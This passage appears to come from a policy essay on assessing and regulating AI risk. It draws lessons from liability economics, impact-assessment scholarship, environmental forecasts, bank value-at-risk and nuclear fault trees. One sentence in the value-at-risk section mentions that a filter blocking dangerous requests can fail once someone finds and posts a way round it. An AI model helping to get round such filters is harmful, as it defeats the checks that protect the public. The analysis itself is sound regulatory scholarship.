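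The company's register will list the catastrophe's exposure as $10 million or less. A copyright lawsuit with a 20% chance of costing $500 million has an exposure of $100 million, so managers who rank risks by exposure will put the lawsuit well above the catastrophe. The catastrophe's entry would be the same whether the possible harm were $10 billion or $100 trillion, since either would bankrupt the company.

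Now suppose a safeguard that costs $40 million a year would halve the chance of the catastrophe. It would save society an expected $5 billion a year and the company $5 million, so a company that considers only its own money will not buy it. The safeguard is worth its cost to society if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 125,000, but to the company only if that chance is above 1 in 125, a gap that better forecasts would not close.

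A larger company has more to lose, so one worth $1 trillion would gain $500 million a year from the same safeguard and would buy it. But it would turn down a safeguard that cost $1 billion and saved society $5 billion. Managers may refuse to risk other people's lives, regardless of the risk register. They would then have to persuade a board whose figures show that the safeguard would lose the company money, while a less scrupulous competitor avoids the expense.

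Liability is the usual remedy, and it can work for ordinary harms. If a product has a 1% chance of causing $500 million in harm and the company must pay for all of it, the company's expected loss is $5 million, the same as society's. But no court can collect $10 trillion from a company worth $10 billion, so stricter liability cannot raise the catastrophic entry above $10 million. Smaller claims often fail too. Kaminski's 2023 law review article, *Regulating the Risks of AI*, explains that opaque systems make it hard to prove what caused the harm, the technical expertise required makes lawsuits expensive, and some harms stay latent.

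A law could also make the company insure itself for more than it is worth. Cover for the full $10 trillion would be impossible, because the fair premium would be $10 billion a year and no insurer could pay the claim. With compulsory cover of $100 billion, the fair premium would be $100 million a year, and the $40 million safeguard would reduce it by $50 million. The company would then buy the safeguard to save money, provided the insurer could tell that it worked. Insurers would need estimates of rare risks, which they currently lack.

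A regulator can act before the catastrophe, while the company still has money to lose. Suppose the law requires the safeguard, the fine for leaving it out is $200 million, and inspectors catch half of the offenders each year. Leaving it out then saves $40 million and costs an expected $100 million. The regulator needs to be confident that the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 125,000, but it doesn't need an exact probability. It also needs to know which safeguards work, and the people who know most about that usually work for the company. This is much of the reason for making companies assess their own systems.

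### The policy baggage of risk regulation

Kaminski thinks there are good reasons to regulate AI as a source of risk, but argues that lawmakers who do so import "policy baggage" from fields such as environmental and health law.

One tendency is to repair a technology without first asking whether people should use it. Kaminski describes an algorithm that helped decide which patients would get extra medical care. It used the cost of past care to measure need. Black patients generated lower costs than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. The researchers who discovered this recommended a better measure, which seems sensible, since somebody has to allocate the extra care.

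A second system, NarxCare, is harder to repair. It scores patients on their risk of opioid abuse, and similar screening has flagged cancer patients as "doctor-shoppers" because they see several specialists. Developers could presumably correct that error, but a fairer score might still not help anyone. Kaminski cites the law professor Jennifer Oliva, who found no scientific indication that prescription monitoring programmes reduce overdose deaths or improve patients' outcomes.

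In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst retells a satirical paper by Keyes, Hutson and Durbin. An algorithm chooses elderly people to turn into food, and Keyes, Hutson and Durbin use audit frameworks to confirm that it is fair, accountable and transparent.

The risk management cycle allows for stopping, and NIST's framework lists decommissioning a system among the possible responses, but the company makes that decision. Few of the laws and bills that Kaminski compared banned any use of AI, and none set up a true licensing system, in which a company needs permission before it can start.

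Risk regulation also handles harms poorly when they are hard to quantify. Identity theft is a privacy harm with a measurable cost, but a loss of dignity or autonomy has no obvious unit, so it tends to be left out of the calculation. Physical dangers can be left out too. Kaminski cites the law professor Daniel Farber, who reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk. Omitting a risk for that reason has the same effect on the total as estimating it at zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

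In *AI's Risky Business*, Budish (2021) expects AI governance to rely increasingly on numbers, because programmers cannot easily put an ambiguous idea such as fairness into code, and regulators want clear rules that judges and engineers can apply. Budish would prefer qualitative judgements reached through discussion among everyone with a stake, and accepts that the results would be less predictable. Such a discussion can take dignity into account, but it is less useful for deciding whether a safeguard is worth $40 million. Kaminski also warns that consultation can overburden the communities most likely to be harmed. An assessor can partly combine the two approaches by calculating what can be counted and describing in words what the total omits.

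Numbers can also make a political choice look technical. Regulators used a conversion factor of one hundred to judge from animal studies whether a substance in food might cause cancer in people. Kaminski points out that this was a policy decision, since the factor did not come from the science. The law professor Wendy Wagner calls presenting policy decisions as science the "science charade".

The retailer's hiring assessment contains a similar choice. The assessor arrived at a shortfall of 800 applicants by assuming that people with career gaps ought to reach recruiters at the same rate as everyone else. An assessor who thought recent experience was relevant to the job would have reported a smaller shortfall, perhaps none. A statistician can calculate the shortfall under either assumption but has no special authority to choose between them.

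Risk regulation seldom compensates the injured. The 240 people a year whom the improved hiring tool still ranks too low are counted in the assessment but receive nothing. Regulation can even take compensation away. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that federal regulation of medical devices overrode injured patients' claims under state law. Lawsuits also help regulators learn about new harms, so a system without them may adapt more slowly.

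Kaminski wants to keep risk regulation because the alternatives also fit AI badly. She suggests using more of its existing tools, such as conditional licences and levels of harm at which a system must shut down, and possibly adding liability and individual rights.

### How companies reshape the assessment

Selbst argues that the companies carrying out such a law will always have some discretion over what they examine and write down, because only a system's builders know enough to assess it. They exercise that discretion while trying to make a profit and avoid lawsuits.

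This need not involve bad faith. Selbst draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. The laws were vague about what compliance required, and employers responded by creating personnel offices, appointing diversity officers and running training. Managers came to talk more about diversity, which they could justify on business grounds, than about discrimination. Judges then accepted the offices and training as evidence of compliance, even where the workplace had become no fairer, so employers had in effect written the rule they were supposed to follow. Selbst expects companies to shape a vague duty to assess AI in the same way.

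Paying an outsider to assess the system may not help much. Selbst expects professional assessors to depend on the companies they assess for income and to seek a reputation for being friendly to them. This is a concern for schemes such as New York City's law requiring audits of hiring tools. Kolt's advice to combine safeguards whose failures are uncorrelated applies too, since five assessors who all need the same client's business may overlook the same problem.

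Selbst proposes that lawmakers set concrete minimum outcomes, because companies can reinterpret only ambiguous requirements. For example, a rule might require one group's selection rate to be at least 80% of another's. The retailer's original tool would fail, because it selected 20% of applicants with a gap and 32.5% of the others, a ratio of 62%. With employment dates removed, the rates are 27% and about 31%, and the tool passes at 88%. The rule would force a large improvement that a general duty to be fair might not. It would also give the retailer a reason to stop there, with 240 people a year still losing out. Selbst acknowledges that the more a law relies on fixed standards, the more companies treat meeting them as the whole task.

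Selbst nevertheless supports mandatory assessments, mainly because they leave a record of what developers built, which alternatives they considered and why they chose as they did. Regulators can use these records to write better rules later. Assessments also make developers think about harm early. Once enough companies have supplied useful records, another one from a similar company adds little, so the policy can succeed even if many companies do the minimum.

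Good practice may also spread, because companies copy respected competitors and their employees share professional norms, but the evidence for this is mixed. Researchers who studied the American trucking industry found that social pressure to go beyond environmental law was likely to be weak where competition was fierce, though large, well-known firms were more likely to go beyond it. Selbst concedes that the hope of good practice spreading may be unwarranted, and notes that a company could present itself as a leader in AI ethics and then fire the heads of its ethics team within three months.

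The argument from shared learning is convincing for hiring tools because hundreds of employers use them, regulators can compare the records, and society survives the mistakes it learns from. It is weaker for catastrophic harm. There are only a few frontier developers, so if one is evasive, much of the record is missing, and that company's model may be the one that causes the disaster.

### Impacts as stand-ins for harm

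Even an honest assessor with plenty of time has to decide what to measure. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues studied impact assessments in several fields and concluded that an "impact" is a stand-in for harm that the parties negotiate. An environmental assessor measures the pollutants in a river as a stand-in for harms such as children falling ill or a family no longer being able to swim there. A retailer assessing its hiring system counts the applicants who fail to reach a recruiter, but the harm to them is months without pay.

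Impact assessments have to use stand-ins for harm, because an organisation needs things it can record and compare. A poor stand-in can leave out the harm that prompted the assessment. In 2018 the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility assessed Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar. Critics had accused the company of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants followed the internationally agreed lists of rights and recorded impacts such as the possibility that accounts spreading hate speech "may not be identified and removed". According to Metcalf and colleagues, the assessment never mentioned the refugee crisis. Still, the assessment and public pressure led Facebook to remove accounts linked to Myanmar's military.

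An assessor can't prove that an assessment found all the important harms, because checking it means searching for harms again, and the second search may also be incomplete. Metcalf and colleagues call this "the assessor's regress". They think it ends only when the assessment goes to a forum, such as a regulator or a court, that the parties accept as legitimate and that can demand changes to the system. In Myanmar, Facebook served as its own forum, because it commissioned the assessment and then decided what to do about it.

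Metcalf and colleagues say that no single group can judge whether the chosen impacts cover the real harms, because regulators lack technical knowledge and contact with the people affected, companies have blind spots and interests of their own, and outside researchers cannot see the design. They therefore want these groups and the affected communities to agree on what to measure, and they reject a list that a regulator imposes. Selbst instead wants the law to specify which harms must count. Selbst's position seems safer, because a company whose agreement is necessary can withhold it until the expensive items are removed. Affected communities could still add to a legal minimum.

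There is also evidence that a forum with formal powers is not always necessary. In the Gender Shades project, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial facial analysis systems were least accurate for darker-skinned women. A year later, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji found that the systems in the first audit had become significantly less biased than those of companies outside it. Embarrassment was apparently enough to make the audited companies improve their systems. But the researchers could test these systems from outside and show anyone the errors. Publicity is less effective when the evidence is inside the company or the harm has yet to happen.

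### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Any forum that judges risk needs a standard to judge it by. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) cites Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped found the formal analysis of risk. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's job is only to estimate the risk, and society decides how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, comparable to the risks of routine living.

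Whether that is the right limit is a question of values. One person disabled for a year loses as many days in total as 365 people disabled for one day each, yet many people would consider the first outcome worse. Engineers can supply both figures without knowing how to weigh them.

Khlaaf and West argue that governments have left this decision open for AI and that developers have taken it over. The limit can then weaken, as a standard scale from safety engineering shows. Engineers rate a protective system by how often it fails when needed. The strictest level allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, while the level two steps lower allows up to one in 100. Suppose tests show that an AI system's safeguard fails once in 500 demands. If a regulator requires the strictest level, the developer has to make the safeguard 20 times more reliable or hold the product back. If the developer chooses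 the level, it can decide the lower one is adequate, and the same safeguard passes.

Khlaaf and West say developers' frontier safety frameworks have been vaguer than this in practice. They criticise commitments to prevent "large-scale catastrophe" that do not define a catastrophe or state what chance of one would be acceptable. They also object to how Google DeepMind used the term "safety case". Engineers traditionally use a safety case to argue, with evidence, that a system meets a limit derived beforehand from society's tolerance for risk. DeepMind's framework used one to help set the target, so choosing the limit was no longer separate from showing that the system meets it. Developers can also argue for accepting more risk on the grounds that the United States must stay ahead of China.

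Khlaaf and West are mainly concerned with military and other safety-critical systems, where an engineer can say what the system is for and count its failures. A general-purpose model has no single use, and nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in 10,000 for an event that has never happened. Khlaaf and West would answer that safety depends on context, so each use needs its own assessment. Assessing each use is practical for a system that selects military targets, but much less practical for a model that millions of people use for any purpose they choose.

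A government would not necessarily set a stricter limit either. By Khlaaf and West's own account, the US Defense Department set up a task force to work out how to evaluate these models, and the project ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The advantage of a public decision is that citizens can see who made it and vote them out.

### Why developers do the assessing anyway

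Defenders of self-assessment can accept much of this criticism and still ask who else could do the assessments. Developers know what data they used, which designs they rejected and which tests went badly. A regulator that excluded them would largely have to guess. Selbst considers impact assessments most useful where a project's effects are unknown, the people who know enough to estimate them have too little reason to do so, and the public has no other way to find out. All three conditions hold for much of AI.

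A written assessment also makes the developer answerable. The retailer can't claim that it never suspected a problem with career gaps, because it recorded in its own assessment that 240 people a year still lose out. An applicant who sues could ask the court to order the company to hand it over. Metcalf and colleagues point out that this would have been possible even under a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019 that would have let companies keep their assessments from the public.

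The same prospect gives the retailer's lawyers a reason to keep the document vague. Selbst expects companies to write vaguer assessments if they have to publish them, and Kaminski describes a similar fear that disclosure would discourage frank discussion of risks within a company. As a compromise, companies could give the full assessment to a regulator, which would publish only the general lessons. Selbst recognises that this secrecy makes it easier for the regulator to grow too close to the companies it oversees.

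Neither arrangement helps if the company never runs the test that would reveal the harm. A cautious lawyer might have advised the retailer not to compare applicants with and without career gaps. A law that requires companies to run specific tests and report the results would take away that option, at least for harms lawmakers already know about.

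## The record of similar methods in environmental planning, banking and nuclear power

Impact assessment came to AI from environmental planning, and many of the methods for quantifying risk came from banking and nuclear engineering. People in those fields have made forecasts for decades, so researchers can compare the forecasts with what happened.

### Environmental impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires US federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before they take a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam or licensing a nuclear plant. The agency has to describe the likely effects, the alternatives and any resources the action would permanently use up. Other agencies and the public can comment on a draft. In the act's first decade, 75 agencies wrote 10,475 statements, and Canada, most of the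 European Community and more than two dozen US states copied the procedure.

The National Environmental Policy Act does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the act forbids only uninformed decisions, so an agency can still build a road after forecasting that it will ruin a valley.

In the same case, the Court held that the act does not require agencies to analyse the worst case. A 1978 regulation had told them to do so, and to estimate its probability, whenever essential information was missing. In 1986 the government narrowed this requirement to unlikely disasters for which there is credible scientific support. Masterman (1989), a lawyer who had served as acting deputy general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), had argued while the case was pending that compulsory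 worst-case analysis would crowd out other ways of evaluating risk and make environmental concerns count for less. A test of credible science is workable for an oil spill, but it would be much harder to apply to loss of control over an AI system, because scientists disagree about whether that scenario is credible.

### How the environmental forecasts turned out

For years hardly anyone checked the forecasts in environmental impact statements. In the 1980s a research team checked those in 29 statements, on projects that ranged from a reactor to a national park plan. Of the 1,105 forecasts, less than a quarter included a number, and only one gave a numerical probability. When the writers rated an effect's significance, they called it insignificant seven times as often as they called it moderate or high.

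The team then collected evidence on 239 of the forecasts:

| How the forecast compared with events | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close, or arguably accurate | 69 | 29% |
| Not shown to be wrong, mostly because it was vague | 85 | 36% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 65 | 27% |
| Clearly wrong, or a harm the statement missed or badly understated | 20 | 8% |

A forecast from St. Paul, Minnesota, was too vague for its writers to be proved wrong. Officials wrote that local schools had "sufficient capacity" for the children from a new housing development, which would have been consistent with enrolment at the nearest school falling or doubling. Officials in Virginia were more definite, writing that there was "no possibility" of bullets overshooting a firing range near new housing. In April 1983, a group of military police fired a few dozen stray bullets into the new houses and yards.

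Some forecasts failed because conditions changed after they were made. The cost-benefit case for deepening a shipping channel near Boston depended on larger tankers using it. Engineers deepened the channel, but the power station that had been the tankers' main customer then closed, and the number of deep-draft ships fell from 30–50 a year to 15–25.

Later audits found a similar mixture. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* covers 865 predictions from 28 British projects. Only 56% could be checked, and 79% of those were accurate or nearly so. In Australia, the ecologist R. C. Buckley reviewed 181 statements and found the predictions less than 50% accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*. These percentages aren't comparable because each auditor tested accuracy differently, but in all three countries a reader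 who trusted the forecasts would often have been misled.

The record on foresight is better. The team interviewed people who knew the 29 American projects and found only three effects that nobody had anticipated, two of them minor and beneficial. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from the institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand (EIANZ), also reports that assessors rarely miss an impact altogether, though they often misjudge its size and tend to leave their uncertainty out of the report. The assessors therefore mostly met the first of the four conditions for making a harm manageable, foresight, but did much worse on the second, estimating size.

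This is encouraging for AI only where the harms are as familiar as those of dams and roads. Assessors of hiring tools may be approaching that familiarity, because employers and courts have decades of experience with discrimination. Nobody has comparable experience with very capable AI agents.

### Whether the statements changed anything

It is harder to show that environmental impact statements changed projects. An agency that expects an embarrassing statement may drop the project before anyone writes one, leaving no document for an auditor to find. Ortolano and Shepard (1995) credit environmental assessment with forcing agencies to take a "hard look" at environmental effects and with helping the affected parties coordinate. They also report the complaint that the model leaves out politics and describes decisions unrealistically.

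The audit of the 29 American statements offers some indirect evidence. Agencies mostly kept their promises to limit harm: of 35 mitigation measures that the team checked, 22 closely matched what the agency had said it would do. An agency that has published a promise presumably finds it awkward to break. (This doesn't tell us whether the measures were any good, or whether the agency would have taken them anyway.)

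Forecasts on controversial subjects were the least accurate. In one case, the EPA warned the Army Corps of Engineers during the comment period that a project would have a particular harmful effect. The Corps flatly denied it, but the effect occurred. The EPA was an outside reviewer and could not make the Corps act on its warning.

An AI developer that publishes its assessment would get some of this outside scrutiny. An assessor can also test forecasts about ordinary AI systems quickly and repeatedly, unlike forecasts about dams. The retailer that expected its corrected ranking tool to leave 240 applicants a year short can count them every quarter. In the American audit, agencies had not kept the records needed to check many of the 239 forecasts. Adequate numerical data existed for only 53% of them, and the shortage was especially bad for effects on wildlife.

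### Value-at-risk

Banks have the data that environmental agencies lacked, because a trading desk learns its profit or loss every evening. From the early 1990s, large banks summarised their trading risk as value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability.

Suppose a bank wants to know the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. The most common method is to calculate how much the bank's current holdings would have gained or lost on each of, say, the last 1,000 trading days. If they would have lost more than $50 million on exactly ten of those days, the bank's 1% VaR is $50 million. The bank then expects to lose more than that on two or three days a year.

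VaR does not measure how far losses exceed it. The bank's VaR would be $50 million whether it lost $60 million or $6 billion on each of those ten days.

Traders can exploit this. Suppose a trader sells a kind of insurance that earns $1 million on most days and loses $1 billion on one day in 200. The position loses about $4 million a day on average. But the 0.5% chance of a loss is below the 1% cut-off, so the position's VaR shows no loss. A bank that limits its traders by VaR would let this trader continue, and would probably pay them a bonus until the $1 billion loss occurred.

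An alternative measure, expected shortfall, is the average result over the worst 1% of days. For this trader it is a loss of about $500 million, which should alert the bank to the risk. Calculating it still requires knowing the 1-in-200 chance of the large loss, and when losses are heavy-tailed, a bank that looks back over only three years of prices may never have seen the worst losses.

### What happened to the banks' estimates in 2007

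O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, compared daily value-at-risk (VaR) estimates from five large US banks with the banks' actual trading results from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. VaR here is the loss a bank expects to exceed on only one day in 100. Before June 2007 the estimates were far too cautious. The banks' average VaR was roughly twice the loss they actually exceeded on one day in 100, and at most of the banks losses almost never exceeded VaR. During the crisis every bank's losses exceeded its VaR significantly more often than one day in 100, and the breaches came in clusters.

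Over the whole period, the breach rate at four of the five banks was statistically indistinguishable from the intended 1%, so an inspector who checked only the average would have passed them. But the estimates were too high when the banks were safe and too low when they were in danger, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

Slow updating explains much of this. The banks' models used about three years of market prices on average, so they took a long time to reflect a sudden change in the market. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, also tried a simpler model that used only a bank's own past results and gave recent volatility more weight. It still produced too many breaches in the crisis, but its breaches were fewer than those of the banks' models and did not cluster. However, a bank can't use it to identify which of its holdings is causing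 the trouble. Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, similarly found that simple models easily outperformed the banks' own at seven large international banks. O'Brien and Szerszeń report that the American banks went back to being too cautious after the crisis.

AI developers who monitor their models every day will have a similar record and should expect a similar problem. A filter that blocks dangerous requests may work for months until someone finds a way round it and posts the method online. The failures then occur close together, but the average failure rate for the year could still look acceptable.

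### Whether strong risk managers helped

The commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis blamed "dramatic failures of corporate governance and risk management" at many large institutions. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said more specifically that senior managers at some firms knew about the risky mortgages on their own books but did not realise that their firms were also exposed through off-balance-sheet vehicles, trading partners and complex securities. Enterprise risk management failed at these firms in its central task, which is to add up such exposures.

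Some banks did better than others, though, and the best evidence for enterprise risk management comes from research into why. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) built an index of how much power risk managers had at 72 US bank holding companies. Four of its six components concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive, whether they are among the bank's five best-paid people, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee includes an independent director with financial experience and whether it meets more often than average.

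Tail risk here means the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of days in the year, which was 4.7% for the typical bank. Between 1995 and 2010, an increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the following year, depending on the statistical model. For a bank at 4.7%, that would mean an average fall of 4.1% to 4.4%. Banks that scored higher before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better profits during it.

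These reductions are useful but small compared with the danger, since a bank that falls 4.1% on its bad days still faces nearly all the risks of a bank that falls 4.7%.

The risk managers may also have had little to do with it, since a cautious bank might both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out, partly by comparing each bank with itself in other years, and concluded that changing attitudes to risk could not explain the whole effect. But they admit that the two explanations are very hard to separate, and they also found that the banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in the following decade and did not strengthen them any more than other banks did. If a near-disaster doesn't make a bank improve its risk management, the bank's character may be what matters.

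By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, so having one no longer distinguished careful banks from careless ones. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 nevertheless required larger banks to set up a risk committee on the board. Banks that already had such committees had shown no lower risk in the crisis, and researchers have found no fall in risk at the banks that set one up only because the law required it. Among banks that chose to have a committee, those whose members had more expertise in risk had fewer impaired assets and better returns for the risk they took. Legislators can order AI companies to appoint a risk officer, but it is harder to make the companies listen to that person.

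Outside supervision seems to have more effect. A 2018 law relaxed oversight of some large US banks. *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) found that those banks then became riskier, both individually and to the financial system, although they had their own risk departments throughout. Their profits and market value rose, and their compliance costs fell. The change presumably made sense for their shareholders, who received the profits while part of the added risk fell on everyone else. An AI developer has the same conflict of interest, usually with no supervisor of comparable power.

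### Fault trees and event trees

Nuclear engineers faced a problem closer to that of catastrophic AI risk, because they needed to estimate the probability of an accident that had never happened in a commercial reactor. In 1957 government analysts estimated how bad a large accident could be, but thought it impossible to say how likely one was. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Massachusetts Institute of Technology professor Norman Rasmussen, tried to calculate both. A history from the American Nuclear Society quotes the doubts of Stephen Hanauer, a government official who had been persuaded that the study was a good idea: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

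The study combined event tree and fault tree diagrams. An event tree starts from something going wrong and traces what could follow, branching wherever a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree starts from a failure and works backward to its possible causes. Its branches meet at "and" gates, where all the causes must occur together, and "or" gates, where any one is enough.

Here is an invented example. A reactor springs a small leak once in 100 years, and the emergency cooling has to come on. The event tree has two branches: if the cooling works the reactor is safe, and if it fails the core melts. The fault tree for the cooling might be:

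cooling fails = (pump A fails and pump B fails) or (operators switch the pumps off by mistake)

Suppose each pump fails one time in 50, independently, and operators make the mistake one time in 500. Both pumps fail together one time in 2,500, or 0.04%. Adding the operators' 0.2% gives 0.24%. Multiplying by the chance of a leak gives one core melt in about 42,000 years.

The breakdown is at least as useful as the total. Operator error accounts for five-sixths of the risk, so adding a third pump would reduce the risk by only 16%, while halving the operators' error rate would reduce it by 42%. The breakdown also makes it easy to see that this error rate is the guess that matters most. If operators make the mistake one time in 50, the core melts about once in 5,000 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that plant risk studies assume far fewer worker errors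 than operating experience shows.

### The 1978 review and Three Mile Island

In 1977 the Commission asked seven experts, including critics and defenders of the study, to examine it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that the method was sound and that regulators should use it more. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its margins of error were much too narrow.

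The reviewers found errors in both directions. The study overstated the risk by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, and understated it by handling common causes badly, meaning single events that disable several safeguards at once. The reviewers were not convinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little as the study claimed. They also pointed out that nobody can prove a set of trees complete, and that an engineer can only give good reasons to think the missing branches add little risk.

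The review group also found that the study's text was so hard to follow that outsiders struggled to check it, and that the staff had ignored or evaded some good objections. It found that the executive summary, which was the part policymakers mostly read, underplayed both the consequences of an accident and the uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) publicised these findings early the next year and withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

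Not everyone in the industry accepted that the numbers might be too low. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on earlier critiques by the power industry's research institute, estimates that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and at worst less than four times too low. But it also acknowledges that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

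The most practical finding of the *Reactor Safety Study* got little attention before the Three Mile Island accident. The study found that interruptions to normal running, small coolant leaks and human error were important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that neither the regulator's research nor its rules adequately reflected this. On March 28, 1979, the water supply to the steam generators at the Pennsylvania plant failed. The emergency supply could not reach them because someone had wrongly left valves closed. A relief valve opened and stuck open, so coolant leaked out for more than two hours, and the operators switched off the pumps that were replacing it. Part of the core melted.

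So the method had identified the right kind of accident, but the regulator had failed to act on it. This is evidence for using the method, but against relying on it alone. In another case, the analysts found that a faulty check valve arrangement was the largest single contributor to the risk of a meltdown in one type of reactor, and the owners of the affected reactors dealt with the problem.

The plant's environmental statement also did well at predicting the radiation dose from an accident. Regulators had estimated that a large loss of coolant would expose the population within 50 miles to a total of about 1,100 person-rem (the sum of everyone's individual doses). After the accident, various groups estimated the actual total at between 300 and 3,500 person-rem, with an average of 1,900. But the regulators had also called such an accident very unlikely, and it happened about 14 months after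 they licensed the plant to operate.

Accident forecasts were not always so accurate. The Department of Energy had expected fires at an oil storage site in Louisiana to be local, with smoke as the main effect. It had also judged the risk of injury to workers too small to consider further. In September 1978 a well there blew out and caught fire, killing a worker and releasing 72,000 barrels of oil. The fire burned for six days.

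### Core melts forecast and core melts observed

The *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. When Lewis and colleagues wrote, the largest commercial reactors had run for a total of about 300 years. At the study's rate, the chance of a core melt in that time was 1.5%, so Three Mile Island came as a surprise, though a single event can't refute the estimate.

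Since then the world's power reactors have brought the total to roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the expected number of core melts in that time is one, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. There have been three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Chernobyl was a Soviet design very unlike the American reactors in the study, and without it the record is quite compatible with the estimate. The record does not support the claim that the estimate was 12 times too high.

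Counting reactors instead of accidents makes the study look worse, because three cores melted at Fukushima, bringing the total to five. If failures were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. But the Fukushima meltdowns were not independent, because one tsunami knocked out the power for all three reactors. The reviewers had said the study handled this kind of common cause badly.

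An estimate within a factor of about three or five is respectable for an event nobody had seen. But it took half a century and several disasters to learn how accurate the estimate was, and an AI developer whose model is on sale for a year or two can't wait that long.

### What nuclear engineers had that AI developers lack

Engineers could draw the trees because they had designed the reactor and knew what each part did. They had failure records for pumps and valves from other plants, and although a core can melt in many ways, physics limits the number. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison with frontier AI fails here. Nobody can list in advance the ways a general-purpose model might fail, and its inner workings are opaque. Pump failures are also not deliberate, whereas a criminal using an AI model has reason to search for failures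 that its engineers missed.

Nuclear power also had the advantage of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that could refuse a licence. The commission ordered a fairly critical review of its own flagship study and published the result. It later sent out a draft of the successor study, which covered five plants, for peer review too. AI companies can also have outsiders criticise their work, but most can choose the reviewers and decide whether anyone else sees the findings.

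Unlike reactor designers, some AI developers can run the complete system millions of times before release and watch it fail, at little cost, if they can safely provoke the failure in a test. These tests give them good data for some branches of a tree, such as how often a filter lets a dangerous request through, but almost none for others, such as how many people would try to build a weapon if they had help.

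Where the data are poor, Lewis and colleagues recommended drawing the trees anyway to find out how an accident could unfold, stating plainly what is unknown, and resisting pressure to give more than an upper or lower bound. An AI developer that followed this advice could still discover that two of its safeguards depend on the same password, but it could not honestly tell a regulator that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 20,000.

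## Experiments and interviews with people who assess AI systems

Environmental assessors rarely missed an effect altogether, but they assessed familiar projects such as dams and roads. People who assess AI systems often have to imagine the effects of a product that nobody has used yet. Companies and governments give them forms to guide this work. Researchers have begun to test whether these forms, and software built for the same purpose, help people notice harms they would otherwise miss.

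### Filling in a form

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) observed that the organisations behind many of the best-known impact assessment forms had published no evaluation of whether the forms worked. They tested three of these forms, from Microsoft, the Canadian government and the US federal Chief Information Officers Council, with 38 students in a university AI ethics course. The students worked in small teams and played the parts of a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a user representative. Half the teams assessed an imaginary general-purpose video chatbot, and the others assessed the same technology as a product for screening job candidates.

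The students answered the same questions before and after the exercise. Half of them changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Afterward, some prioritized harms that no student had listed before, such as job losses among people who would never use the product.

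The new harms they noticed depended on the form. Five students who had used Microsoft's form added stereotyping to their main concerns, and nobody else did. Only the US form had a question about children under 18, and several of the students who used it began to worry about children. A form is therefore useful when its writers know about a harm that the assessor doesn't. But a question about race and sex would not have led the retailer to test for career gaps, and if every employer used the same form, they would all tend to miss whatever it left out.

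The study had no comparison group that discussed the chatbot for the same length of time without a form, so discussion alone may have changed the students' minds. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and call their evidence preliminary. They report that all three forms worked less well for the general-purpose chatbot. One student pointed out that the problems would depend on which industry used the chatbot, something the form could not account for in advance.

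*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact* (Deng, Barocas and Vaughan, 2024) presents a form for researchers in technology companies to assess the possible harms of their work. The team revised it repeatedly with 25 such researchers and 16 people experienced in impact assessment or related work. They then gave 15 research interns at a large company a week to complete the form for their own projects, and the interns spent an average of 81 minutes on it. One intern had assumed that a tool for blind people could do no harm, but after completing the form had found consequences they "never thought of" and planned to change the design.

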